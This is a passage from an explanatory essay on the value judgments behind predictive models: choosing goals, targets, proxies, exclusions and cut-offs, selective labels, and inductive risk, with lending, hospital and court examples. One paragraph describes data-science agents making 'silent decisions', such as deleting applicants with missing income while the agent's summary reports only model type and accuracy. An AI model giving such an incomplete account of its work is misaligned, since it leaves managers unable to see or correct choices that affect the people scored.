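# Value judgments in building predictive models, and what AutoML and data-science agents do with them

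## What a predictive model is built from, and which steps involve value judgments

A predictive model is a program that takes facts about a case and estimates something not yet known about it, such as whether a borrower will repay. Most such models now come from machine learning, in which software works out the formula from past cases instead of following rules written by a person. Lenders, employers and advertisers use these models, and courts, child-protection agencies and welfare offices increasingly do too (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2018). That paper, *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, catalogues the choices, often unstated, that people make in building such a model. Lending is one of its two running examples and is convenient to follow here, because it has few steps and most people have encountered them as applicants.

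### From a goal to a decision

Suppose a lender wants help deciding which applicants should get a loan. Its pipeline is the full sequence of steps that produces a model whose output someone uses in a decision. The first step, before there are any data, is to choose a goal. A bank may want profit, while a public lender may also want to reach people whom the banks turn away. Mitchell and colleagues note that more data will not resolve a conflict between goals. The lender also decides which actions to consider, usually granting or refusing the loan. A longer loan at lower interest is also possible, but a model built for a yes-or-no decision will never output that option.

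The lender cares about something like creditworthiness. This is the construct, and like most constructs it is hard to measure directly. The lender therefore needs a proxy, a measurable quantity to use in its place, and the obvious candidate is whether past borrowers repaid. Stored as a column of known values (labels), one for each past loan, this proxy becomes the target, the quantity that the model learns to predict.

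People easily confuse the construct with the target. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (Black, Naidu and colleagues, 2023) describes a classroom exercise in which 37 students, all of whom had taken at least one machine-learning course, heard a 45-minute lecture on the pipeline and then had to define a prediction task. The finance team wrote that its task was to assess creditworthiness, which is not a well-defined target. On the organ transplant team, some members proposed deciding who should receive an organ, while others proposed predicting who would receive one. A model that predicts who would receive an organ reproduces past hospital practice, good or bad. One class is weak evidence, but Black and colleagues say it fits their experience with working developers.

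The lender next removes some past borrowers' records, perhaps those for business loans or for loans too recent to have run their course. Each rule for removing records is an exclusion criterion. Refused applicants are another large group missing from the training data, although no rule excludes them. They have no label because the lender can observe repayment only by people it lent to, yet the finished model will score people like them. This problem is usually called selective labels.

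Features are the pieces of information that the model may use as input. *Values and inductive risk in machine learning modelling* (Karaca, 2021) works through a textbook case in which they include income, savings, profession, age and financial history. Age, like race and sex, is a sensitive attribute, meaning that law or ethics treats it as a doubtful basis for decisions. The choice of features affects individuals, because applicant A can score above applicant B with one set of features and below B with another.

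The model in Karaca's example multiplies each feature *x* by a weight *w*, adds up the results and approves the applicant if the total exceeds a threshold *d*:

*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ > *d*

The software typically starts with weights set to zero or to small random numbers. It runs through the past loans, adjusting the weights and threshold each time it misclassifies one, and stops when the total error is as low as it can go without the model merely memorising its training data.

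To compare candidate models, the lender needs a metric, a number by which to rank them. Accuracy, the share of cases that a model classifies correctly, is the most familiar metric, but it can mislead. If 50 borrowers in 1,000 failed to repay, a model that approves everybody is 95 per cent accurate but identifies none of those 50. The lender's last choice is the cut-off, the score above which it acts. In the formula above, the cut-off is *d*, and the lender approves applicants who score above it. If a model instead outputs the probability that an applicant will not repay, the lender refuses anyone above the cut-off.

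### A test for value judgments

Some of these steps have right answers. For example, somebody can look up whether a column of dates puts the day or the month first. A choice is a value judgment when the data do not settle it, reasonable people differ on it, and it changes who gains or loses.

The lender has to define what counts as failing to repay. Lenders call this "default", but the word also means the option a software tool uses when its user specifies none, so "loan default" is the safer term. A loan default could mean one missed payment, three months of arrears, or only a debt that the lender has written off. The period matters too. Suppose Ana, who works in tourism, misses two payments in her first winter but has repaid everything by the end of the loan, while Ben pays on time for thirteen months and then stops for good. The rule "any missed payment in the first year" counts Ana as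 a loan default but not Ben, and the rule "written off at any time" does the reverse. The payment records are the same in both cases, and nothing in them favours either rule.

Reasonable people disagree about the definition. A manager who has to chase late payers wants to know about Ana, an investor wants to know about Ben, and a debt adviser would object to treating someone who paid late as someone who never paid. The choice also changes who gets credit, since a model trained on the stricter rule will tend to penalize features associated with irregular income. Defining a loan default is therefore a value judgment on all three counts.

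Choosing a random seed mostly does not involve a value judgment. A seed is the number from which a program generates its random numbers, and it can affect the starting weights and which records land in the training set. The data do not determine which seed to use, but nobody has a reason to prefer 17 to 42, so reasonable people have nothing to disagree about. Two seeds may well produce slightly different models, and an applicant close to the cut-off may then pass with one and fail with the other, but nobody can tell beforehand which applicants will benefit from a given seed.

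Choosing a random seed can involve a value judgment. An analyst who trains fifty models from fifty seeds and keeps the one with the smallest gap between men and women is no longer choosing at random, and the rule for choosing that model deserves the same scrutiny as the choice of target. People may also disagree about whether chance should settle borderline applications.

### The argument from inductive risk

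Philosophers of science discussed a version of this problem long before machine learning. In *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), Richard Rudner argued that because evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. In his examples from factory quality control, people want far more certainty before accepting that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than before accepting a batch of belt buckles. Carl Hempel later called the chance of such an error "inductive risk".

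For the lender, the argument comes down to a short calculation. Let *p* be the probability that an applicant will not repay, *B* the cost of lending to someone who does not repay, and *G* the cost of refusing someone who would have repaid. Refusal is the cheaper course on average when

*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *G*, which is the same as *p* > *G* / (*G* + *B*).

If a bad loan costs the lender as much as a lost customer, the lender should refuse when *p*, the probability of a bad loan, is above 50 per cent. If a bad loan costs five times as much, it should refuse above about 17 per cent. The data can help to estimate *p* and the money a typical bad loan loses, but not how much each error ought to count. In Karaca's account, that depends on how the bank trades risk-taking against security, and the ratio between the two errors can be used in training, so that banks with different attitudes to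 risk get different model weights from the same records. The ratio would change again if it included the harm a refusal does to the applicant. Standard evaluations also assume that every error of a given type does equal harm. Mitchell and colleagues object that being refused a loan for an education is very different from being refused one for a holiday home.

Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, extended the argument from the final verdict to earlier stages of research: choosing a method, labelling data and interpreting them. Her labelling example is the closest to model-building. Pathologists evaluated the same slides of rat livers, from a 1978 study of the pollutant dioxin, three times between 1978 and 1990, and counted different numbers of tumours each time. In 1990 seven pathologists applied a new classification scheme and still had to settle their disagreements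 by majority vote. Calling every doubtful slide healthy makes dioxin look safer than it may be and leaves the public to bear the risk, while calling every doubtful slide malignant may burden industry with needless rules. The paper industry had asked for the 1990 count, and Maine relaxed its dioxin regulation afterwards.

The main reply to Rudner came from Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*. He argued that scientists should report probabilities and leave the decision to the people who face the consequences, rather than accept or reject hypotheses themselves. Suppose that tests make it likely that a batch of polio vaccine is free from active virus. A doctor about to inoculate a child and a vet about to inoculate a monkey may want different degrees of assurance, so no single verdict from the laboratory would suit both, but each could use the same reported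 probability to decide. Rudner had anticipated this reply, writing that to report a probability is already to accept the hypothesis that the probability has that value. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept that hypothesis either, though he considered the objection one of the most serious difficulties for his own view.

Philosophers still disagree about the argument from inductive risk. Henschen (2021), in *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?*, holds that its defenders, including Douglas, have failed to refute Jeffrey. Uygun Tunç and Tunç (2025), in *Is the value-free ideal of science untenable?*, go further and hold that the argument fails. They accept that science can err but deny that this alone is a reason to let social values set its standards of evidence.

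For a lender, Jeffrey's reply is good advice up to a point. A model that outputs "12 per cent" leaves the loan officer free to choose the cut-off, while a model that outputs only "refuse" does not. But somebody defined the event being predicted before training began, and Jeffrey's division of labour starts only after that choice. If the target was any missed payment in the first year, moving the cut-off won't tell the officer how likely the bank is to write off the loan. Sterkenburg, in *Values in Machine Learning* (2025), finds some of the arguments that learning algorithms must be value-laden too hasty, but he also places the choice of outputs before the learning, as part of formulating the problem.

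The case for treating the choice of target as a value judgment does not depend on who is right about inductive risk. As Douglas points out, it is widely agreed that values have a legitimate role in choosing which problems to pursue. Those who want science free of values place that choice outside science proper. That may be a fair description of a laboratory, but at a lender somebody still has to pick the target, and that person may well be the analyst who then builds the model.

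### How a choice drops out of sight

Rudner warned against making value decisions "intuitively, unconsciously, haphazardly". Two kinds of software have since made that easier.

Automated machine learning (AutoML) is software that searches over data preparation, model types and settings to get the best score on a given target and metric. In the basic form that *Can Fairness be Automated?* (Weerts, Pfisterer and colleagues, 2023) describes, the user supplies a dataset and a metric and gets back a model and the preparation steps that feed it. The paper adds that many important design choices lie outside the modelling stage, which is the part AutoML mostly covers.

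A data-science agent is a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, that takes data and an instruction in ordinary language, then plans, writes and runs analysis code. An instruction such as "predict which customers will default" doesn't specify what counts as a loan default or which records to use, so the agent's code has to specify both.

With or without such software, a choice can go unnoticed in four ways. First, a tool's default may make it. A default cut-off of 50 per cent treats the two kinds of lending error as equally costly, whether or not anyone at the bank believes they are. People relied on defaults before machine learning. Douglas observed that researchers seldom argue for a particular level of statistical significance and usually take it from the tradition of their field or from their statistics package.

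The lender can instead leave the choice to a search for the best score. If the lender is unsure whether to include postcode as a feature, it can have the software try models with and without it. The software will keep postcode if it raises the score even slightly, although the score doesn't measure fairness and nobody has decided that an address is a fair reason to refuse credit.

An agent may also make an unreported choice, which some papers call a silent decision. For example, its code might delete every applicant whose income is missing, while its written summary gives only the type of model and the accuracy. A manager would have to read the code to find out about the deletion.

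Some choices are already in the data because whoever built the dataset made them. American credit reports drop a bankruptcy after seven or ten years, depending on its type, and Mitchell and colleagues class this as a decision about how people ought to be evaluated, more than a question of accuracy. They also describe a gap with no such reasoning behind it, in which some repayment histories cover only formal banking institutions. People who borrowed and repaid informally, as immigrant communities have often done, therefore look less reliable than they are. A lender that buys such data takes on both decisions and can't find either by reading its own code.

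The table lists the choices in pipeline order. Each choice comes with a question for whoever commissions or builds the model and two answers a lender might defend.

| Choice | Question | Two answers a lender might defend |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | What should the decision achieve, and for whom? | Profit for the bank; wider access to credit |
| Actions | What can the decision-maker do besides say yes or no? | Nothing else; offer a longer loan at lower interest |
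| Construct | What do we actually care about in each case? | Ability to repay; likely profit from the customer |
| Target and proxy | Which recorded event stands in for it, over what period? | Any missed payment in the first year; a debt written off at any time |
| Source of the data | Who collected the records, and what did they leave out? | The bank's own past loans; a credit bureau's files |
| Exclusion criteria | Whose records come out, and why? | Remove applicants with no stated income; keep them and estimate it |
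| Features | What may the model know about a person? | Everything on file; nothing about where the person lives |
| Sensitive attributes | Between which groups will someone compare the results? | Men and women; combinations of sex, age and race |
| Metric | What makes one model better than another? | Fewer wrong decisions; less money lost |
| Final model | Which of several models with similar scores goes into use? | The top scorer; the one that staff can explain |
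| Cut-off | How likely must the bad outcome be before someone acts? | 17 per cent; 50 per cent |

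## Choosing what to predict and what data will stand in for it

No later step in the pipeline checks whether the target was well chosen. Training fits the model to the target, the metric measures how far the model's predictions are from it, and the cut-off applies to those predictions. A model with a badly chosen target can therefore pass every test its builders set and still select the wrong people for places or loans.

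Suppose a hospital has a limited number of places in a programme of extra nursing and wants a model to help fill them. It could arrive at a target in four steps:

1. Name the construct in words, without mentioning any column of data. "Patients whose health will suffer most without extra care" is a construct. "High-cost patients" is already a proxy.
2. List the recorded quantities that could stand in for it, including any that would take work to obtain. The hospital might consider next year's spending, emergency admissions, the number of chronic illnesses that flare up, or blood tests.
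3. For each candidate, ask how it departs from the construct, and for whom. Spending leaves out illness that nobody treated, so it understates the need of people who have trouble getting to a doctor.
4. Fix the period over which to count the target and, if the target is a yes or a no, the line between them.

It matters most whom a proxy is wrong for. Random errors affect everyone alike, but if the proxy is wrong in the same direction for one group, the model moves places from that group to others, and more training data will only make it do so more reliably.

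*Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) lists the constructs and targets of eight deployed systems, and the gaps between them are often easy to see. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses a screening tool to help decide which families to investigate. The construct is child maltreatment, but the target is placement in foster care or repeated referral within two years, both of which depend partly on what officials and callers choose to do. Facebook's suicide prediction system is meant to predict suicide risk, but its target is whether an assessor rated someone as high-risk, so the model predicts the assessors' opinions.

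### How a target changes during a project

Teams rarely follow the four steps in order. In *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, Passi and Barocas (2019) draw on six months of fieldwork, during which one of them worked as a data scientist on a corporate team. They follow a project for a company they call CarCorp, which sold car dealers "leads", the details of people who wanted a car loan but had poor credit scores or little credit history. CarCorp's project manager wanted to improve the quality of the leads so that dealers would keep buying them.

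Staff disagreed about what made a lead high quality. Some thought it depended on the person's salary, others on whether the dealer had the right car in stock. They settled on defining it by whether the dealer could finance the person. Dealers had different approval rules, so the task became matching each lead with the dealer most likely to approve the person. The team needed records of past approvals to do this, but few dealers shared them because they had little to gain.

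The team turned to credit scores instead. CarCorp had these for only about 10 per cent of its leads, and only as ranges, because US law barred it from getting exact scores from the credit bureaus without each person's consent. Its suppliers also used different ranges; one might use 476–525 and another 451–500. While a data scientist was trying to reconcile them, the business analysts suggested predicting only whether a lead's score was above or below 500, because according to market analysis and trade wisdom, a score above 500 greatly improved the chance of approval.

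Too many leads fell in the range 476–525, on both sides of the cutoff, and the best models did slightly better than chance. Adding free tax data for each zip code didn't help. The team considered buying commercial credit data but couldn't tell whether it would help without buying it first. Two months later the company halted the project.

The team had changed the target from quality to finance, then to dealers' decisions, then to credit scores and finally to a score above 500. It made these changes because of missing records, a privacy law, a rule of thumb and the price of a dataset. According to Passi and Barocas, the team did not explicitly debate the ethics of any of them, although the targets had different consequences. Matching leads to dealers gives almost everyone a chance with some dealer, but it copies the dealers' past preferences, including any prejudices. A cutoff of 500 excludes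 everyone below it, including people dealers had been willing to lend to, but it may also put forward people dealers used to overlook. Passi and Barocas do not think it is obvious which is fairer. The choice meets all three conditions for a value judgment, but the team made it to clean up inconsistent data.

That is one project at one company, though Passi and Barocas saw similar dynamics in others. *Measurement as Bricolage* (Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) found much the same in interviews with fifteen data scientists in education and healthcare. They wanted a target that measured the construct, that a model could predict well, that colleagues could understand, that would work at other sites and that took few resources to obtain. They tended to compromise on how well the target measured the construct rather than on how well a model could predict it. One went ahead with a project only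 if the model reached an AUC of 0.7 (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one). The paper suggests that performance is easier to insist on because it is a single number.

One interviewee set out to predict the complications of diabetes. Heart disease proved hard to predict, so the researcher switched to kidney function, which was so closely related to the biomarkers already in the data that the model may not have been predicting anything. The researcher accepted this because the aim was to demonstrate a method, but would have worried more about a model used in a clinic. Another interviewee measured students' "academic work ethic" by the gap between their actual grades and the grades their test scores predicted. Students flagged by the model were more willing than others to copy homework, which is some evidence for the measure, but an evening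 job or a long illness could produce the same gap.

Only one of the fifteen data scientists described dropping a project because of a flaw in the target. The project's model predicted coeliac disease test results with good accuracy. The data scientist then realised that doctors had tested only people who already looked ill, whereas the clinic wanted to screen everybody.

The sample is small and came from the researchers' own professional networks, but both studies suggest that teams start from the data they have and work back to a construct. Guerdan and colleagues do not want to replace this with top-down planning, because trying things out can produce better targets. For example, one data scientist worked with a vet to define animal diseases, looking at misclassified pets and revising the rules 20 or 30 times. The sensible compromise is to let the target change, but to ask each time how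 the new one departs from the construct and for whom.

### Medical spending as a proxy for need

American health systems use software to find patients for programmes like the one in the hospital example, which offer dedicated nurses and extra appointments to people with complex needs. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) uses the inputs, scores and later outcomes from one widely used tool at a large academic hospital, covering 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients between 2013 and 2015.

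The tool used a year of insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medication and past costs but not race, to predict each patient's total medical spending the following year. The hospital automatically put forward patients who scored above the 97th percentile and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. A count of diagnoses is itself a proxy, since it misses illnesses that no doctor has recorded, but laboratory results and vital signs also showed that Black patients were sicker at the same score. They had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol.

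Obermeyer and colleagues simulated how a tool without the gap would allocate places. They replaced healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the Black and White patients at the cutoff were equally ill. The Black share of patients automatically put forward rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

The tool predicted spending, as it was built to do, and did so about equally well for Black and White patients. Among patients in the top 5 per cent of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. But Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, and a model that accurately predicts spending reproduces that difference. All the patients had insurance, so the researchers point to other obstacles, such as transport, work and childcare, and to patients' distrust of doctors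 and doctors' prejudice.

Cost was a defensible choice. The programme aimed partly to save money, sicker people generally cost more, and the Society of Actuaries judged ten widely used tools by how well they predicted cost. The researchers trained three new models in the same way, each on a different target. The table gives the results for each model's top 3 per cent of patients.

| Target | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
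|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

A hospital could defend predicting any of the three. The models trained on total cost and on chronic conditions predict avoidable costs almost equally well, but the share of Black patients among those selected is nearly twice as high with the chronic-conditions model. Even that share, 26.7 per cent, is well below the 46.5 per cent in the simulation, which used the illnesses patients turned out to have, information that is not available when a model makes its predictions.

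The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. The manufacturer and the researchers then trained a new version using the same data, features and process, but changed the label to an index that combined health with cost. At equal scores from the original tool, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. With the new label, this excess fell by 84 per cent, to 7,758.

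### A perfectly accurate model that picks the wrong patients

A hypothetical example shows why nobody noticed the problem earlier. Groups A and B each contain 100 severely ill and 100 moderately ill patients. Group B's patients get less treatment for the same illness, so their care costs 60 per cent as much as group A's. The hospital has 250 places, and its model predicts every patient's cost to the dollar.

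| | A, severe | A, moderate | B, severe | B, moderate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Cost of each | $12,000 | $8,000 | $7,200 | $4,800 |
| Places if the hospital ranks by cost | 100 | 100 | 50 | 0 |
| Places if it ranks by need | 100 | 25 | 100 | 25 |

Ranking by cost gives group A 200 places and group B 50. Fifty severe patients in B get no place, while 100 moderate patients in A do. Ranking by need admits all 200 severe patients and splits the remaining 50 places equally between the two groups' moderate patients, so each group gets 125.

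No accuracy test can reveal the problem, because the cost model makes no errors in either group. The patients chosen by cost account for 74 per cent of all spending and those chosen by need for 70 per cent, so an analyst or data-science agent who compares the two rankings by share of spending will keep the cost model. Better features can't improve a perfect prediction, and in an ordinary model they can increase the harm from a biased target. The fault appears only when someone uses a measure other than cost and sees that a patient who costs $8,000 in A is less ill than one who costs $7,200 in B.

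### Five sources of bias in a target

Treating cost as need is one of several ways a label can mislead. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes five, which it calls target variable bias. A court trying to predict which defendants will commit crimes if released before trial may face all five.

Outcome measurement error is a systematic gap between the construct and the proxy. The court cares about new crimes, but its records contain arrests, and police arrest more people where they patrol more. Using spending as a proxy for need is the same kind of error.

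Intervention effects arise when a past decision changed the outcome. If setting a high bail makes a defendant more likely to reoffend, the records combine the defendant's own risk with the effect of the bail. In a medical example from Wang and colleagues, an algorithm learned that patients with asthma were less likely than others to return to hospital. Their risk was lower because hospitals had been sending them to intensive care, where they received better treatment. A hospital that acted on the prediction without accounting for this might have stopped sending them there.

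Selective labels affect courts as well as lenders, since nobody can observe whether a detained defendant would have been re-arrested if released. Selection bias makes this worse when the people with missing outcomes differ from the rest. If judges detained most defendants from one neighbourhood, the data contain few outcomes from there, and the model will probably predict badly for new defendants from that neighbourhood.

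Confounding occurs when something outside the records influences both the decision and the outcome. Suppose judges tend to release defendants whose relatives come to court, and family support also makes re-arrest less likely, but the files do not mention the relatives. Released defendants will then be re-arrested less often than detained defendants with identical files would have been if released, and no adjustment based on the files can fully correct for that.

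If the decision cannot affect the outcome, as when estimating the nutritional content of a meal, only measurement error remains. Guerdan and colleagues point out that laboratory studies of people working with AI often use such tasks, while deployed systems often inform decisions that change the outcome. They also reviewed methods for combining human and machine judgment and identified five that assume the proxy and the construct are the same.

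### Checking a proxy before training

A team can't test a proxy on held-out data, as it would a model, because nobody has recorded the construct the proxy stands in for. Social scientists have long had this problem with quantities such as intelligence or democracy. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2021) brought the checks they use into machine learning. The table applies most of these checks to medical spending.

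| Check | Question | Spending as a proxy for need |
|---|---|---|
| Face validity | Does it look right at a glance? | Yes, sicker people usually cost more |
| Content validity | Does it cover the whole construct? | No, it leaves out untreated illness |
| Convergent validity | Does it agree with other measures of the same thing? | Broadly, but Black patients are sicker at the same spending |
| Discriminant validity | Is it free of things it should not measure? | No, it also reflects how easily people can get care |
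| Predictive validity | Does it go with outcomes known to be related to the construct? | Yes, high scorers account for many avoidable hospital costs |
| Consequential validity | What happens when people act on it? | Healthier White patients get places ahead of sicker Black patients |
| Reliability | Does measuring again give the same answer? | Yes, the bills add up to the same total each time |

A team that checked only face validity, predictive validity and reliability would accept spending as a proxy. The checks do not produce a score, and someone still has to decide how much each failure matters.

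Guerdan and colleagues recommend two further tests that need little theory. One is to train the model on one proxy and evaluate it on several others, as Obermeyer and colleagues did with costs and illnesses. For example, a child-protection agency could train a model on foster-care placement and check its scores against hospital admissions and repeat referrals. Good results on all of them are somewhat reassuring, but the proxies can share a fault if the same officials produced them.

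The other is a thought experiment called the Oracle Test, which they take from earlier work on child welfare. The team imagines a model that predicts the proxy perfectly and asks what would still worry them. The example with 250 places is an Oracle Test with numbers. The test is free, and a team can do it before anybody has collected any data.

### The period and the line

Even with a good proxy, someone has to choose the period it covers. Colleges use a tool called Navigate to find students at risk of dropping out, and Wang and colleagues report that its target varies by college. It may be enrolment until the next autumn, graduation within four years, or graduation at any time. A student who takes a year off to earn money and graduates in the sixth year counts as a success only under the third definition.

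One of the data scientists interviewed for *Measurement as Bricolage* chose the period for measuring an outcome by asking when the intervention could be expected to make a difference. That meant the next question or lesson for a small change to an online maths course, and end-of-year results for many changes at once. This rule is sensible because a period that is too short misses the effect, and one that is too long mixes it with the effects of other events.

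Using a threshold to turn a quantity into a yes or no discards the differences between values on the same side of it, and people often borrow the threshold from others. CarCorp took its threshold of 500 from the industry. Another interviewee suggested predicting whether university applicants would achieve a grade average above 3.0, because teams on similar admissions projects had used that figure.

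The Adult dataset shows how much such a threshold can matter. It comes from a 1994 US Census survey, and researchers have used it for decades to test learning methods and, more recently, corrections for unfairness. The task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. In *Retiring Adult*, Ding and colleagues (2021) rebuilt the data with actual incomes so that they could vary the threshold. They found that $50,000 was at the 76th percentile of income overall, but at the 88th for Black people and the 89th for women.

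A rule that predicts that no woman earns more than $50,000 is right about 89 per cent of the time. A standard model was about 85 per cent accurate overall, 91 per cent for Black people and 93 per cent for women. It appears to work best for the groups that usually fare worst, mainly because so few of their members earned more than $50,000. When Ding and colleagues changed this threshold, the measured gaps between groups changed, and so did the apparent benefit of the fairness corrections.

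Where the decision allows it, it is safer to predict the quantity itself and let the decision-maker choose a threshold afterwards. Jeffrey gave scientists similar advice about probabilities. It works better here, because a model that predicts income lets the decision-maker apply any threshold, instead of the single one built into a model that predicts "over $50,000".

### Whether to predict at all

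Wang and colleagues doubt that better targets are enough. They use the term "predictive optimization" for systems that use machine learning to predict something about a person's future and then make decisions about that person based on the prediction. They compiled 47 examples from 387 articles, reports and web pages. They examined eight of these against seven objections and found at least partial evidence for every objection in every case. Some of that evidence is indirect and comes from similar systems or the researchers' own analysis, partly because the companies disclose so little. In the 2023 draft, they called such systems "presumptively illegitimate", meaning that developers should have to justify them before use. In the abstract of the version published in 2024, they write more mildly that the approach fails "on its own terms".

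One of the seven objections is the mismatch between the target a model predicts and the construct it stands for. In an invented example, a state grants driving licences to teenagers according to their predicted risk of an accident. Accidents are too rare to train on, so the developers use speeding violations instead, and roads end up less safe than the developers promised. Social scientists use proxies too, but mostly to describe groups. When an official uses a proxy to decide about one person, that person bears the whole error.

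The obvious reply, which Wang and colleagues make themselves, is that people made these decisions before, often badly. Human judgment is inconsistent, expensive and sometimes prejudiced, and people who rely on it need not state their goals. Fixed rules are crude, officials seldom test them, and well-organised groups get their own categories added.

The care programme partly supports the reply. Doctors made the final decisions for many patients, and 19.2 per cent of those who joined were Black. Picking at random among patients with similar scores would have made that share 18.3 per cent, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health within each band of scores would have made it 26.9 per cent. In that hospital, a better label would have raised the share of Black patients far more than the doctors' discretion did.

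Wang and colleagues counter with research that found that COMPAS, a tool American courts use to assess defendants, was no more accurate than people with little or no expertise in criminal justice. They add that human decision-making, though messy, leaves room to argue about values, while a model applies one answer to everybody.

Comparisons between people and models also tend to favor the model. Guerdan and colleagues observe that researchers usually score both against the recorded label. If that label is cost, a doctor who prioritizes a very sick patient with low bills is marked wrong, even though the decision is good when judged by need. A finding that the model beat the experts is therefore weak evidence until someone checks it against a better measure of the construct.

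Asking whether such a measure exists is more useful than asking whether prediction is legitimate in general. The hospital had records of illness, and changing the label removed most of the measured bias. A court has no record of crimes that never led to an arrest, so it can't retrain the model on them or check how well the judges did. The case for refusing to predict is much stronger there, especially because a wrong prediction can put someone in jail.

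Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, want researchers to treat predictive systems as interventions and study what happens to people as a result, which means comparing each system with what would actually replace it. The group of more than thirty includes all four people who wrote *Against Predictive Optimization*. There, Wang and colleagues suggest, among other things, a lottery among everyone who meets a minimum standard, though not for decisions such as bail.

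In the example with 250 places, a lottery among all 400 patients would admit about 125 of the 200 severe cases, compared with 150 under the flawed cost model. But the lottery would raise a severe group B patient's chance of a place from 50 to 62.5 per cent, and lower a severe group A patient's chance from 100 to 62.5 per cent. The hospital would have to decide whether admitting more severe patients justifies using a model that turns away severe patients only from group B.

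## Deciding which people and records count

People drop out of the data in three ways. Sometimes nobody observed their outcome, as with a refused loan applicant who has no repayment record. Sometimes a rule removes them, such as one that keeps only loans at least two years old. Data cleaning can also delete or alter a record because a value is missing or looks wrong. Refused applicants are the easiest to forget because nothing in the lender's code removes them.

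### Outcomes that nobody observed

The gap left by refused applicants is the selective labels problem, and it renews itself each time the lender retrains its model:

1. People apply, and the lender approves some of them.
2. The lender finds out whether those it approved repay, and learns nothing about the rest.
3. It trains a model on the approved applicants.
4. It uses the model to score everyone who applies, including people like those it used to refuse.
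5. The cut-off determines who gets a loan, and therefore whose repayment the lender sees next.

*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) models the last step. If a lender's model scores a bad risk as good, the person gets a loan and the mistake shows up in the records, but someone wrongly scored as a bad risk gets no loan, so there is never a repayment record to correct the mistake.

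*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) uses bail as its example. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (Chang and Wiens, 2024) lists other examples, including medical testing, child welfare, hiring and financial audits.

More data of the same kind does not help. Suppose 1,000 applicants have no credit history. A loan officer interviews them and approves the 100 who seem most reliable, and 10 of those fail to repay. The model's only input is the empty credit history, so it estimates the risk at 10 per cent. If 360 of the 900 refused applicants would also have failed to repay, the true risk for the whole group is 37 per cent. With ten times as many applicants, the lender would see 100 failures among 1,000 loans, which is still 10 per cent. The estimate would be more precise, but it would still describe only the people the officer approved. In symbols,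 the model learns P(*y* | *x*, approved), but the lender needs P(*y* | *x*), where *y* is failure to repay and *x* is the recorded features.

The records alone barely narrow down the true risk, which is 1 per cent if all 900 refused applicants would have repaid and 91 per cent if none would have. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives such limits for cases where the decision-maker saw something that nobody recorded.

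To get a single figure, the lender must make an assumption about why the outcomes are missing. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) sets out the three standard cases. Outcomes are "missing completely at random" if the lender approved people by lottery. They are "missing at random" if approval depended only on recorded features, as when staff always follow the scoring model. They are "missing not at random" if approval also depended on something unrecorded that bears on repayment, such as a loan officer's impressions. A lender can rarely use its data to distinguish the last two cases, because that would require the unrecorded information.

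De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) say in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that the usual statistical corrections often fail, even when the data include everything the decision-makers knew. One difficulty, according to Mitchell and colleagues, is that judges may never have released anyone with certain combinations of features, so there are no outcomes to learn from.

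### When the model ranks people backwards

Selective labels can do worse than hide a risk. In an invented example, doctors read a heart tracing (an electrocardiogram) and decide whom to send for an invasive test. They test 90 per cent of patients with an abnormal tracing. Among patients with a normal tracing, they test 90 per cent of those who are ill, whose symptoms or blood results worry them, and 5 per cent of the rest.

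| | Normal tracing | Abnormal tracing |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Ill | 100 (10%) | 300 (30%) |
| Ill among those tested | 90 of 135 (67%) | 270 of 900 (30%) |
| Ill among those not tested | 10 of 865 (1%) | 30 of 100 (30%) |

A model that uses only the tracings and is trained on tested patients will rate a normal tracing as more than twice as dangerous as an abnormal one. Among untested patients, abnormal tracings are more dangerous than normal ones.

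Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, found this pattern in data from an American emergency department. They trained three models on patients who had undergone the invasive test. Among these patients, the models had an AUC of 0.74 to 0.77 for predicting who would go on to have a stent or bypass. Among untested patients, their AUC for predicting a major cardiac event within 30 days was 0.38 to 0.48, where 0.5 is chance. The comparison is imperfect because the two outcomes differ and a cardiac event does not prove that doctors missed something. But the models also did worse than chance at predicting deaths. In a simulation, even a score that gave the exact risk of every tested patient had an AUC of only 0.38 among the untested.

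The choice of target made a large difference. Models trained on three types of heart attack, using data from a Chinese hospital, scored 0.68 to 0.71 among the same untested patients. A model trained on unstable angina, which can leave the tracing normal, scored 0.31. Schubert and colleagues therefore recommend choosing targets that the model's inputs can reveal, and evaluating models on people whom doctors did not choose to test.

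### What to do about refused applicants

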